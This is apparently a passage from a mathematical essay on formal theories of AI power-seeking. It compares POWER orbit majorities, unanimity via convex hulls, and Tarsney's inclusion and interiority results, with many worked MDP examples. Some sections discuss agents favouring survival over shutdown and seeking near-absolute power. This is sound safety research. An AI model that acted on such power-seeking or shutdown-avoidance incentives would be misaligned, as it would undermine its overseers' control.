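Under independent uniform rewards, A's POWER is n/(n + 1) and B's is 1/2, so the difference is always less than 1/2. The guaranteed ratio has no upper limit. Going from 10 terminals to 500 multiplies it by 50 but raises A's POWER only from 0.91 to 0.998.

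For decision rules, the count also ignores how much more likely one choice is than another. In the Pac-Man example, a Boltzmann agent's choices become more random as the temperature rises. Above a temperature of about 10.4, a fruit is more likely than death in all six orders, up from four. At temperature 100, the agent still chooses death between 32% and 35% of the time. It has a larger majority than the maximising agent, even though it barely responds to the utilities.

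The ratio also excludes ties. Adding states that neither A nor B can reach produces more ties, as in the earlier example with 95 such states, so even a thousandfold majority can come from an orbit in which A and B tie for nearly every reward function.

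## How this differs from dominance over all rewards and from a single average

A majority of any size still allows some goals to favour B, but for some pairs of states no goal does. Suppose we change the working example so that A leads to x and y instead of y and z, while B still leads only to x. Under a known goal, A then has POWER max(R(x), R(y)) and B has POWER R(x). An agent at A has B's only option and one more, so no goal gives B more POWER than A.

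A has *unanimous dominance* over B if A's optimal value, with the starting reward removed, is at least B's under every reward function. Like POWER, the definition leaves out the starting reward because the agent can't affect it.

A state that is never behind can still be ahead in fewer arrangements than one that is sometimes behind. When the five rewards all differ, the new A is ahead in 60 of the 120 arrangements and tied in the other 60, while the original A is ahead in 80 and behind in 40.

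### Four claims, from strong to weak

The statement "A has at least as much power as B" can now mean four different things:

- Unanimity: A has at least as much POWER as B under every reward function.
- Orbit majority: in every orbit, A is ahead at least as often as B.
- Invariant averages: A has at least as much POWER as B under every permutation-invariant distribution.
- A single average: A has at least as much POWER as B under one chosen distribution.

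Unanimity implies orbit majority. If B is not ahead under any goal, averaging over goals cannot put it ahead, so B has no wins in any orbit. Orbit majority implies the claim about invariant averages by Lemma B.3, because a permutation-invariant distribution is the only member of its orbit. That claim covers any single average whose distribution is permutation-invariant.

If the chosen distribution is not permutation-invariant, only unanimity guarantees the result. In the original example, A has an orbit majority, but B has more POWER when the reward of x ranges from 0.4 to 1. Unanimity amounts to the single-average claim holding for every bounded distribution, because a known goal is also a distribution.

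Orbit majority counts how often each state has more POWER across an orbit, while an invariant average also depends on how much more it has. Drawing a goal uniformly from one orbit gives a permutation-invariant distribution, and every permutation-invariant distribution is a mixture of such draws. The claim about invariant averages therefore holds exactly when A's POWER, summed over the orbit of each single goal, is at least B's. The count and the sum can disagree within an orbit of goals because one large advantage can outweigh several small disadvantages in the sum. Orbit majority still implies the claim about averages because Definition 6.5 also applies to distributions, including the uniform draw from an orbit. Permutations leave that distribution unchanged, so its own orbit has only one element, and orbit majority requires A's average POWER under it to be at least B's.

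### The convex-hull test

We can't check every reward function individually, but we can test unanimity exactly using geometry. POWER corrects a visit distribution from A by removing the initial visit to A and multiplying the rest by (1 − γ)/γ. The corrected entries add up to 1, so we can read them as a lottery over states. For a reward vector r, the POWER of A is the largest g · r over the lotteries g that A offers.

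Mathematicians call the function that assigns this largest product to every r the *support function* of the set. The *convex hull* of a set consists of all weighted averages of its members, so two points give the line segment between them and three points give a triangle. Border (2019), in *Support Functions*, a set of lecture notes for an economics course, states the standard theorem connecting the two. A point lies in the closed convex hull of a set exactly when, for every r, its product with r is no larger than the set's support function. Applied to each of B's lotteries in turn, the theorem gives the test:

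A unanimously dominates B exactly when every normalised visit distribution of B lies in the convex hull of A's.

If one of B's lotteries is 30% of g₁ and 70% of g₂, its value under any goal is the same weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the larger one. Conversely, if the test fails, one of B's lotteries lies outside A's hull, and a flat boundary separates it from the hull. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards B's lottery, defines a reward function that gives this lottery a higher value than anything A offers.

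In the changed example, B's lottery gives x with certainty, and A has that lottery too. In the original example, A's hull contains only mixtures of y and z, so the lottery that gives x with certainty lies outside it. Under the goal that gives reward 1 to x and 0 to everything else, that lottery has a higher expected reward than anything in A's hull.

To prove an orbit majority, Turner and colleagues look for a permutation that carries B's options into A's and undoes itself when applied twice. When B's lotteries are already among A's, the identity permutation, which leaves every state where it is, will do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses the identity this way in one proof, which compares two states. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the first state has every long-run option the second has and more, and under independent uniform rewards its POWER is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the second.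 Only an orbit majority has to be proved, but in that limit the second state never has more POWER than the first, whatever the goal.

Taking the hull matters when chance is involved. Suppose A offers a choice between x and y, while B leads to x or y with equal probability. B's lottery is halfway between A's two options, so A unanimously dominates B. But no swap of states turns an even lottery into a certainty, so A's set does not contain a copy of B's. Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper derives an orbit majority from such a copy, so it does not apply here, even though the majority exists.

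The test also shows that if A offers only one lottery, its hull is that lottery alone, so A can dominate B over all rewards only if B offers exactly the same lottery. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves a matching result about single decisions. If two acts have different expected consequences, each is more rational than the other under infinitely many possible desires.

### Examples that separate the claims

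Each row of the table below has one fewer "yes" than the row above it. In the last column, the single chosen distribution draws each reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The last row uses γ = 0.9.

| A leads to | B leads to | Unanimity | Orbit majority | Invariant averages | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y, as the agent chooses | x | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| y or z, as the agent chooses | x | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
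| y or z, by a fair coin toss | x | No | No | Yes, always equal | Yes, equal |
| A forced step, then a choice of three terminals | A choice of two other terminals | No | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, P is the lottery that gives x with certainty, and T is the coin toss. Under a permutation-invariant distribution, every state has the same mean reward, so P and T have equal averages. But if one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, T has the higher expected reward under two thirds of the permutations. If one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, P does, so neither lottery has a majority in every orbit.

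This separation also holds when the averages differ. Suppose the agent at A can tilt the coin so that y and z have probabilities of 60% and 40%, or the reverse. It will tilt the coin towards whichever state has the higher reward, which raises A's POWER by a tenth of the expected gap between R(y) and R(z). A then has more POWER than B under every permutation-invariant distribution, except those in which all states always have the same reward.

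A still has no orbit majority. This can be seen from the five reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to the other four. If the 0 is on y or z, A gets 0.6 and B gets 1. If it is on x, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Otherwise they tie. B therefore has more POWER under two of the reward functions, and A under only one. But A's POWER summed over all five is higher, 4.2 against 4, because A is ahead by 1 in the one case and behind by only 0.4 in each of the other two.

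The fourth row is the 2019 example in which the ranking depends on the discount rate. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, A has POWER 0.725 and B has 0.667. Suppose instead that there are eight states in all and one, chosen uniformly at random, has reward 0 while the others have reward 1. An agent at B can always reach a reward of 1, so B has POWER 1. An agent at A loses a tenth of its reward when the forced step has reward 0, so A has POWER 0.9875. Both distributions are permutation-invariant, but A has more POWER under the first and B has more under the second. Christian Tarsney proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no complete ranking of situations can avoid such conflicts.

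### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney studies unanimity in a different setting. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes, and its goal is a utility function over those outcomes. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries over outcomes. The agent can choose between strategies at random, so every mixture of available lotteries is also available and the set is convex.

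One position has at least as much power as another by *inclusion* if it offers every lottery that the other offers. By the hull test, this holds exactly when every utility function ranks the first position at least as high as the second.

Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility and picks at random between equally good options. He requires the distribution over its utility functions to be permutation invariant, to give positive probability to every region of utility functions with positive volume, and to give probability zero to the set of utility functions that value all outcomes equally.

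By Proposition 1, if one set of lotteries strictly includes another, a random agent has a better than even chance of choosing the larger set. The proof takes a lottery that only the larger set contains. Some utility function assigns it more utility than anything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. Together, these functions have positive probability. In every other case, the best lotteries in the two sets are equally good, so the agent picks between the sets at random.

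For a choice between {x, y} and {x}, that chance is 3/4 if x and y never have exactly equal utility, because the agent strictly prefers the larger set half the time and is indifferent the other half. In the original example, where the choice is between {y, z} and {x}, it is 2/3 if utilities never tie. Unanimity makes only a modest difference to this probability. The main difference is that when the agent doesn't strictly prefer A, it loses nothing by going there under unanimity but may lose a great deal under an orbit majority.

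Inclusion guarantees only weak unanimity because some agents may be indifferent between the two sets. An agent that values x above y gains nothing from having y available as well, so any penalty for reaching the larger set would make it choose the smaller one. *Interiority* removes these ties by requiring every lottery in the smaller set to lie inside the larger set and off its boundary. By Proposition 2, a random agent then chooses the larger set with probability 1. Starting from the best lottery in the smaller set, the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and remain inside the larger set. Only an agent that values all outcomes equally cannot improve its choice this way.

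Suppose there are three outcomes. B gives each of them probability 1/3, while A lets the agent choose one outcome to have probability 0.6 and gives the other two 0.2 each. A's expected utility is 0.6 times the mean of the three utilities plus 0.4 times the largest. B's expected utility is the mean, so A's is higher unless the three utilities are equal.

Neither proof uses permutation invariance, so the conclusions hold for any distribution that meets the other two conditions, even one that heavily favours some outcomes over others. Conclusions drawn from an orbit majority can fail under such a distribution, as in the earlier case of an agent likely to care about x.

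Interiority is very hard to satisfy because every lottery in the smaller set must give positive probability to every outcome. If an agent at B can make even one outcome certain, or rule one out, no other position beats B in this sense. This excludes every example in the table.

An agent with *absolute power*, in Tarsney's sense, can bring about any outcome with certainty. Every possible lottery is available to it, so by inclusion, absolute power unanimously dominates every other position. By interiority, this dominance is strict only over positions from which the agent cannot make any event certain. An agent that wants x and can already secure it gains nothing from absolute power.

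### Is the result trivial?

The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set that it contains. Stated this way, inclusion hardly seems to need a theorem. Gallow makes a related criticism of some definitions of power. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition. But a free supply of birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes that advanced AI systems will pursue them. Power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends, so if we don't know those ends, we don't know what its power would look like or whether it would come at our expense.

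Thorstad makes a similar point about POWER. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, so agents would unsurprisingly seek it. The results apply equally to a dangerous agent and to one that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Tarsney grants that his first two propositions are elementary but defends them on two grounds. The first is that they help predict what agents would give up to have one set of options rather than another. Suppose an agent must accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach the larger set. Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept the risk if it is small enough. Under inclusion, some agents may accept it, but none would give up anything to have the smaller set instead.

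The hull test shows how large a risk is acceptable, which the definition of power alone does not. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, suppose that trying to reach A carries a probability p of ending at x instead. The lowest probability of x that the agent can achieve is then 0.2 + 0.8p. B's even lottery stays inside the set as long as this figure is below 1/3, which requires p to be below 1/6. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes would therefore accept a 15% risk of ending at x, even if x is its worst outcome.

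Tarsney's second reason is that inclusion covers several more specific claims. A destroyed agent can do nothing further, so it has only one lottery available. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, its options include the destroyed agent's only option. Free information is similar, because an agent that acquires it can ignore it and act as it would have before. This is close to Good's theorem, which states that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney considers the case for all-purpose resources such as money or energy more tenuous, since it assumes that they help with every possible end.

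The survival argument also assumes that the description of an outcome leaves out whether the agent still exists. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is its own destruction, which it could not achieve by doing nothing. In an MDP with shutdown as a terminal state, a reward function can assign any value to that state. Survival then dominates shutdown only if the surviving agent can also reach shutdown on the next step. Otherwise immediate shutdown is better under some reward functions, and survival has at most an orbit majority.

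Gallow's criticism applies less directly to inclusion than to the definition he discusses. Whether one set of lotteries contains another is a fact about the environment, which we can check without knowing the agent's ends. Tarsney points out this difference. The criticism also applies less directly to POWER comparisons across an orbit, where the theorem has to establish which state has more POWER more often. Turner and colleagues also deny that optimal policies seek POWER by definition, and they give an environment in which the action leading to more POWER is less often optimal.

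The comparison with birthday candles still partly applies to Proposition 1, because inclusion does not measure how much larger one set is. Suppose the smaller set contains only x, and the larger set adds a lottery with a 99% chance of x and a 1% chance of y. A random agent strictly prefers the larger set whenever it values y above x, so it chooses that set with probability 3/4. The probability would be the same if the larger set offered y for certain, although the expected gain would be a hundred times greater. We can therefore infer little from the proposition about how hard an agent would work for more power.

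Gallow also questions whether more options are always better, since a longer menu takes more time to consider and having more options than others can cause resentment. These drawbacks do not contradict Proposition 1. If having y available makes other people resentful, then choosing x from the longer menu leads to a different outcome from choosing x when it is the only option, so the larger set no longer includes the smaller one. Such drawbacks make inclusion harder to find in practice.

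### Trade-offs

Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because in most choices each option closes off something that another leaves open. He still thinks the results can be useful as idealisations, much as Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free.

Even a short delay is enough to break unanimity. In the earlier example, A offers x or y and B offers only x. If a waiting state w sits between A and its two terminals, every lottery from A gives w a probability of 1 − γ, so certainty of x lies outside A's hull for every γ below 1. An agent that cares only about x gets 1 from B and γ from A.

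The orbit majority still holds despite this delay at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose B is ahead under some distribution. Since A can also reach x after waiting, the mean reward of x must be higher than that of w. If we swap the rewards of x and w, B leads to the lower mean, while A collects the higher one during the wait and can then do at least as well as B. The swap therefore turns every loss for A into a win. For example, with reward 1 on a single state, A wins when the 1 is on w or y and loses only when it is on x.

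In a larger family of states, orbit majority ranks many more pairs than unanimity does. Suppose there is one starting state for every non-empty set of terminals, from which an agent can go directly to any terminal in that set. Orbit majority ranks every pair of starting states, with the larger set at least as high, whether or not the sets overlap. Unanimity ranks a pair only if one set contains the other. That covers 12 of the 21 pairs with three terminals, 57,002 of 522,753 (11%) with ten, and about 0.6% with twenty.

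To get this coverage, we have to treat a goal and its rearrangements as equally relevant. Unanimity needs no such weighting, and it holds for whatever goal the agent has. If A unanimously dominates B, an agent at A loses nothing by not being at B. We learn nothing about any one goal from an orbit majority. In the example with the delay, an agent that wants only x does better at B, and would do so even if A led to a thousand other terminals.

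## Combining comparisons: broken chains and pairs with no verdict

Orbit majority compares two states at a time. These comparisons can often be chained to rank three or more states, but chaining can fail when A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, yet A does not rank at least as high as C. Some pairs have no verdict, meaning that orbit majority holds in neither direction.

### Two majorities and one ranking

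Turner and colleagues warn against a related mistake in a footnote to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper's main example includes three states: a dead end, a state where the agent can stay or alternate with a neighbour, and a state where it can also move to a neighbour and remain there. The second ranks above the first, and the third above the second. This does not show that most distributions rank all three states in that order, because the orbit members that support one comparison need not support the other.

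Every pair of states can have a clear majority even when the full order holds in only a minority of placements. Suppose B leads to x, A leads to y or z, and a new state C leads to any of three other terminals. If the six rewards are all different, we can place them on the terminals in 720 ways. A has more POWER than B in 480 of these placements, C has more than A in 432, and C has more than B in 540. But the full order, with C first, A second and B last, holds in only 240, or one third. It is still the most common of the six possible orders. The next most common, with A first and C second, holds in 180.

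### A chain that breaks

The three pairwise verdicts in that example are consistent, but pairwise verdicts can conflict, as the next example, worked out by hand here, shows. The agent starts in one of three states, L, Q or M, and chance alone determines whether it ends in terminal x, y or z.

| Starting state | Probability of x | Probability of y | Probability of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
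| Q | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| M | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

L and Q differ only in their probabilities of x and y. L has more POWER when x has the higher mean reward, and Q has more when y does. Swapping the rewards of x and y reverses which state has more POWER, so each state has more equally often in every orbit. The same argument applies to Q and M if we swap x and z. L therefore ranks at least as high as Q, and Q ranks at least as high as M. Both statements also hold in reverse.

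L and M have no verdict, because each loses to the other in some orbit. If chaining worked, they would also win equally often in every orbit. Subtracting M's probabilities from L's leaves +1/3 on x and −1/6 on each of y and z, so L is ahead exactly when the reward of x is above the average of the other two. With reward 1 on one terminal and 0 on the others, this happens in one of the three placements, so M wins two to one. With reward 0 on one terminal and 1 on the others, it happens in two of the three, so L wins two to one.

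Orbit majority is therefore not transitive. Mathematicians require transitivity of a partial order, so despite the symbol ≥most, the relation is not one.

The chain can fail even when every comparison between neighbours is strict. Suppose an agent at Q may also move one percentage point of probability from z to y, and an agent at M may move one point to y from either x or z. Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper makes a ranking strict when the set containing the copy also has an option outside it that is the unique best one for some goal. M therefore ranks strictly above Q, and Q strictly above L. But one point is too little to change any result between L and M in the two orbits above, so that pair still has no verdict.

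### Why two swaps are not enough

The proof of Proposition 6.6 requires a relabelling that restores the original labels when applied twice. Exchanging x and y turns L's probabilities into Q's, and exchanging x and z turns Q's into M's. Each exchange meets the requirement, but doing one after the other sends x to y, y to z and z to x. This combined relabelling must be applied three times to restore the original labels. No other relabelling of the terminals turns L into M, because the three probabilities are all different.

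A rotation can turn one win for L into another. Suppose y has reward 0 and the other two terminals have reward 1. L is then ahead of M by 2/3 to 1/2. Rotating the rewards moves the 0 to z, and L is still ahead, by 5/6 to 2/3. The proof would need this rotation to produce a win for M.

The same example is a problem for Proposition 3 of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney defines a third kind of power, *permuted inclusion*, which one position has over another if it offers all of the other's lotteries after some relabelling of the outcomes. The proposition states that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power in this sense. The proof assumes that a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled version as to prefer the relabelled version to the original.

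This is true when the relabelling undoes itself, but not for L and M. Each is a relabelling of the other, so by Proposition 3 a random agent should choose them equally often. But if the agent wants just one of the three outcomes, each equally likely, it chooses M two times out of three. Tarsney also requires some probability on every region of utility functions, but that probability can be small enough to leave the two-thirds figure almost unchanged. His Proposition 4, which replaces inclusion with interiority, relies on the same assumption. Allowing only relabellings that undo themselves, as the 2021 paper does, removes the problem.

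### Majorities that run in a circle

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority votes among three options can form a cycle, with each option losing to another, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. We can reproduce his paradox exactly by rotating the probabilities once more. This gives a state N that leads to x, y and z with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The three goals that give reward 1 to a single terminal correspond to the voters.

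| Terminal with reward 1 | POWER of L | POWER of M | POWER of N | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | L, N, M |
| y | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | M, L, N |
| z | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | N, M, L |

M beats L under two of the three goals, L beats N under two, and N beats M under two. If we give one terminal a reward of 0 and the others a reward of 1, the cycle reverses.

The cycle exists only within single orbits. Orbit majority, which must hold in every orbit, cannot contain a cycle with a strict step. Suppose A ranks at least as high as B, B as C, and C as A. By Lemma B.3, under any permutation-invariant distribution, A has at least as much POWER as B, B as C, and C as A, so all three have equal POWER. An equal mixture of all n members of an orbit is such a distribution, so the differences between A's POWER and B's must sum to zero across the orbit.

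If we replace each member with an equal mixture of the other n − 1, the mixtures also form an orbit. A's lead over B under each mixture is −1/(n − 1) times its lead under the member left out, so A's wins and losses swap. A must have at least as many wins as losses in both orbits, which is possible only if the two numbers are equal.

Therefore, if A ranks at least as high as B and B ranks at least as high as C, the pair A and C may have no verdict, but C can never rank strictly above A.

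### When chaining is safe

Turner and Tadepalli prove a result they call "limited transitivity". If A has an n-fold majority over B, that majority remains when we replace A with a state that is never behind A, or B with a state that is never ahead of B. Every win for the original A is still a win after the replacement, and no new losses appear. A chain of comparisons can therefore include one orbit majority as long as the other links hold in every case.

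Combining comparisons can settle some that are hard to make directly. Suppose an agent at A can choose between u and v, while an agent at D goes to x or y by coin toss. A's options do not contain a copy of D's coin toss. But A ranks at least as high as a state that offers a choice between x and y, and that state ranks at least as high as D. Therefore A ranks at least as high as D.

Chaining is also safe when the combined relabelling undoes itself. If two relabellings each undo themselves, their combination does too exactly when the order in which they are applied makes no difference. For example, exchanging x with y and u with v is safe because the two exchanges involve different states, but exchanging x with y and then x with z fails this condition because both exchanges move x and their order matters.

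Even when the combined relabelling is a rotation, a different relabelling may take the first state to the last. For three states that lead with certainty to x, y and z, the two exchanges again combine into a rotation, but exchanging x and z takes the first state directly to the last. This is why orbit majority consistently ranks the earlier family of starting states, which has one state for each set of terminals. The problem with L and M comes from their unequal probabilities.

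Large majorities can also make up for the lack of a suitable relabelling. Suppose A has an n-fold majority over B, and B has an n-fold majority over C. In a given orbit, let a be the number of times A loses to B, and b the number of times B loses to C.

- A can lose to C only where A loses to B or B loses to C, so it has at most a + b losses.
- A beats C wherever A beats B and B does not lose to C, which gives at least na − b wins.
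- A also beats C wherever B beats C and A does not lose to B, which gives at least nb − a wins.

The larger of the last two numbers is at least their average, (n − 1)(a + b)/2, so A has at least (n − 1)/2 wins over C for every loss. Two threefold majorities therefore always chain into an ordinary majority, and two 99-fold majorities chain into a 49-fold one. For ordinary majorities, n is 1 and the bound is zero, so it does not rule out cases like L, Q and M.

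Comparisons of averages can always be chained. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A has at least as much POWER as C under every permutation-invariant distribution, even if A and C have no orbit verdict. L and M have equal POWER under all such distributions.

### Pairs that no ranking can settle

For other pairs, even the averages conflict. Tarsney uses one to prove his Proposition 5, which rules out any complete ranking of situations that predicts what random agents will choose. His example works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With three, the options are:

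- The veto: the agent removes one outcome, and each of the other two has probability 1/2.
- The boost: the agent raises one outcome to probability 3/5, and each of the other two has probability 1/5.

Suppose one outcome has utility 1 and the others 0. The agent gets 1/2 from the veto, by removing a worthless outcome, and 3/5 from the boost. These values are the same whichever outcome has utility 1, so the boost is better throughout the orbit. Now suppose one outcome has utility 0 and the others 1. The agent gets 1 from the veto, by removing the bad outcome, and 4/5 from the boost, so the veto is better throughout that orbit.

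Let the best outcome have utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost is worth 3/5 + m/5, so the veto is better when m is above 1/3, the boost is better when m is below 1/3, and the two are tied when m is 1/3. Permuting the utilities never changes m, so the result is the same for every reward function in an orbit but differs between orbits.

Tarsney explains the conflict by distinguishing agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, so it mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst, so it mainly wants to make the few good ones more likely. He draws a similar contrast based on how an agent's utilities are distributed. If they are clustered except for a few outliers, the agent wants influence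 over those extreme outcomes. If they split into a high group and a low group, it mainly wants an outcome in the high group.

To complete the proof, he has to turn these two kinds of goal into distributions that meet his conditions for a random agent. Drawing only goals with exactly one good outcome treats all outcomes alike, but it gives probability zero to almost every utility function. Instead, we can put 99% of the probability on goals where one outcome has utility between 0.95 and 1 and the others have utility between 0 and 0.05, and spread the remaining 1% over all utility functions. For every goal in the 99%, the boost is then worth at least 0.57 and the veto at most 0.525, so a random agent chooses the boost at least 99% of the time. A similar distribution built around goals with one bad outcome makes the agent choose the veto at least 99% of the time. A complete ranking must put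 the boost first, the veto first, or the two level, and in each case one of these distributions contradicts it.

The proposition also rules out numerical measures of power that seem reasonable. Tarsney considers one that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set. For three outcomes there are eight sets, including the empty set and the full set. The measure ranks the veto (0.6875) above the boost (0.65), but every agent with m below 1/3 would choose the boost.

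With a more specific assumption about goals, we can rank the pair. If utilities are independent and uniform, m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a random agent chooses the veto with probability 2/3. We could also rank the pair if we knew only that m was always above 1/3, which doesn't tell us which outcomes agents favour. The veto would then win in every orbit we still had to consider. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived without reference to how agents get their goals will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict choices.

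### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain nearly absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to make any outcome certain, and no agent, easy or hard to please, can do better than that. He grants that real agents will almost certainly never have it, and that it may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. But small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to their value, so nearly absolute power should be nearly as attractive.

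In the three-outcome example, suppose an agent has near-absolute power, meaning it can give any outcome a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% falling on the worst outcome. This power is worth at least 0.99 to every agent. The boost is worth at most 0.8, so every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes prefers near-absolute power to the boost. The veto is worth more than 0.99 only if m is above 0.98, and even then the agent would lose at most 0.01 by exchanging it for near-absolute power. With independent uniform utilities, a random agent prefers near-absolute power to the veto 98% of the time.

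Easy- and hard-to-please agents can differ again when trying for more power is risky. Suppose an agent that has the veto can gamble it for absolute power, but gets its worst outcome if it fails. A hard-to-please agent with m = 0 takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 50%. At m = 0.9 the chance has to be above 95%, and an agent with m = 1 never takes the gamble, because it can already avoid the only outcome it dislikes.

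Tarsney therefore limits his exception to agents with a good chance of success, and excludes cases where the downsides are very large or the agent's prospects are already very good. He thinks we could learn something from convergence arguments about future AI systems capable enough to have such a chance. We would learn much less about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and seeking more power usually means taking large risks and giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

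## From more power to which action is optimal

The comparisons so far rank states, but an agent chooses actions. Even if A gives more power than B, an agent that can go to either may choose B. It may prefer the states on the way to B, or it may have a quicker route to the states that A leads to.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* therefore defines two separate properties of an action. One action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is higher. The *optimality probability* of an action, at a given state and discount rate, is the probability that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. For a known reward function, this probability is either 1 or 0. The probabilities of different actions can add up to more than 1. For example, if every state has the same reward, every action is optimal with probability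 1.

Optimality probability assigns a number to each distribution over reward functions, so we can count over orbits with it as we did with POWER. The result compares only two actions. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, going right is more likely to be optimal than any other single action, but its probability of being optimal is only 2/5.

### Proposition 6.9

We can turn the working example into a choice of actions by adding a starting state s, from which the agent can go to A or B. As before, A leads to y or z, and B leads only to x. If one of the six states has reward 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has six members. The last column of the table adds shortcuts from s to y and from s to z.

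| State with reward 1 | More POWER | Optimal action at s | Optimal action with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Tied | Either | Any |
| A | Tied | Go to A | Go to A |
| B | Tied | Go to B | Go to B |
| x | B | Go to B | Go to B |
| y | A | Go to A | Go straight to y |
| z | A | Go to A | Go straight to z |

Counting over permutations of the reward function, A has more POWER than B by two to one. Without shortcuts, going to A is optimal more often than going to B, by three to two, because the agent now also collects the reward of A or B on the way. With shortcuts, going to B is optimal more often, by two to one, even though the POWER of A and B has not changed.

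Proposition 6.9 gives conditions under which such a reversal cannot happen. It compares two actions, a and a′, at a state s. The main condition is that the visit distributions of policies that choose a at s contain a copy of those of policies that choose a′. In the example, exchanging A with B and x with y turns the one future through B into a future through A. Exchanging x and y alone would not be enough, because the copy has to include the states visited on the way as well as the destination.

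Given such a copy, the proposition has two conclusions, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ in the orbit-majority sense.
- If the only way from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ is to take one of these two actions, or an equivalent one, then a is optimal at least as often as a′ in the same sense.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. The second also holds for unbounded reward distributions, because a probability exists even when the average reward is undefined.

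The first condition is needed because POWER depends on everything the agent can do from the next state onwards. If the agent could return to s after a′, it could then choose a different action, and the copy condition does not cover the resulting futures. Returning to s after a is harmless because extra futures can only raise the POWER that follows a.

The second condition rules out the shortcuts. When the reward is on x, going to B is optimal. The swap moves the reward to y, and going to A would then be optimal if the shortcuts didn't let a third action reach y sooner. The first condition is still met with the shortcuts, so the conclusion about POWER holds, but the one about optimal actions fails.

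### Checking the conditions

The main example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* has eight states. From the start state, the agent can go left to u₀, right to v₀, or into a dead end. Here, u and v replace the paper's symbols.

- From u₀, the agent can move to u₁ or u₂. It can stay at u₁ or move to u₂, but from u₂ it can only go back to u₁.
- From v₀, the agent can move to v₁ or v₂. It can stay at either of these or move to the other.

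Swapping each u with the v of the same number turns every future on the left into a future on the right, so the copy condition holds. The agent cannot return to the start after going left, so the first reachability condition holds. It can reach the u states only by going left and the v states only by going right, so the second reachability condition also holds. Going right therefore ranks at least as high as going left, both for seeking POWER and for being optimal.

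The ranking is strict if going right also offers a *non-dominated* future outside the copy, meaning one that is the unique best choice for some reward function and discount rate. The agent can go straight to v₂ and stay, or pass through v₁ first and then stay at v₂. Passing through v₁ is never the unique best choice, because its value is a weighted average of the values of staying at v₁ and staying at v₂. Going straight to v₂ is the unique best choice when only v₂ has a reward, so the ranking is strict for all discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

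A strict ranking does not require a lead in every orbit. If one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, left and right win three times each. They tie when the 1 is on the start, because every action is then optimal, and when it is on the dead end, because neither left nor right is. If instead one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, right wins twice, when the 0 is on u₀ or u₁, because an agent on the left cannot avoid either. Left wins once, when the 0 is on v₀, and the other five cases are ties.

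These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and no test based only on the environment's graph could be both. An earlier version of the paper proves this with two actions that are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are independent and uniform. If the graph stays the same and the rewards are still independent, but each is at most t with probability t², one of the actions becomes more likely to be optimal, with a probability of about 54% at γ = 0.5.

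### Where agents end up in the long run

Step-by-step copies are rare in complicated environments. Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry because it considers only *average-optimal* agents, which maximise their long-run average reward, and any finite number of early steps has no effect on that average. The theorem replaces visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Staying at u₁ gives u₁ a share of 1, and alternating between u₁ and u₂ gives each a share of 1/2.

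The theorem compares two sets of these long-run options, D and D′, where D contains a copy of D′. It requires that no state that appears in D or D′ also appears in any other non-dominated long-run option. Then, in every orbit, ending up in D is average-optimal at least as often as ending up in D′. The result is strict if D also has a non-dominated option outside the copy.

A four-state example shows why disjointness matters. From the start state, the agent can go to a terminal state x or to a state y. At y it can stay or move to w, and from w it can only return to y. Its long-run options are therefore x, y and alternating between y and w. Although exchanging x and y makes {y} a copy of {x}, x can be best more often than staying at y. If the four states have rewards 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 in some order, x is best in five of the 12 arrangements, staying at y is best in four, and alternating is best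 in three.

The tally is uneven because alternating also uses y. When x has 0.8, y has 0 and w has 1, x is best. Exchanging the values of x and y doesn't make y best, because alternating then averages 0.9 against 0.8 for y. If we put both options that use y into D, no option outside D and {x} overlaps with either set, and D beats {x} by seven to five.

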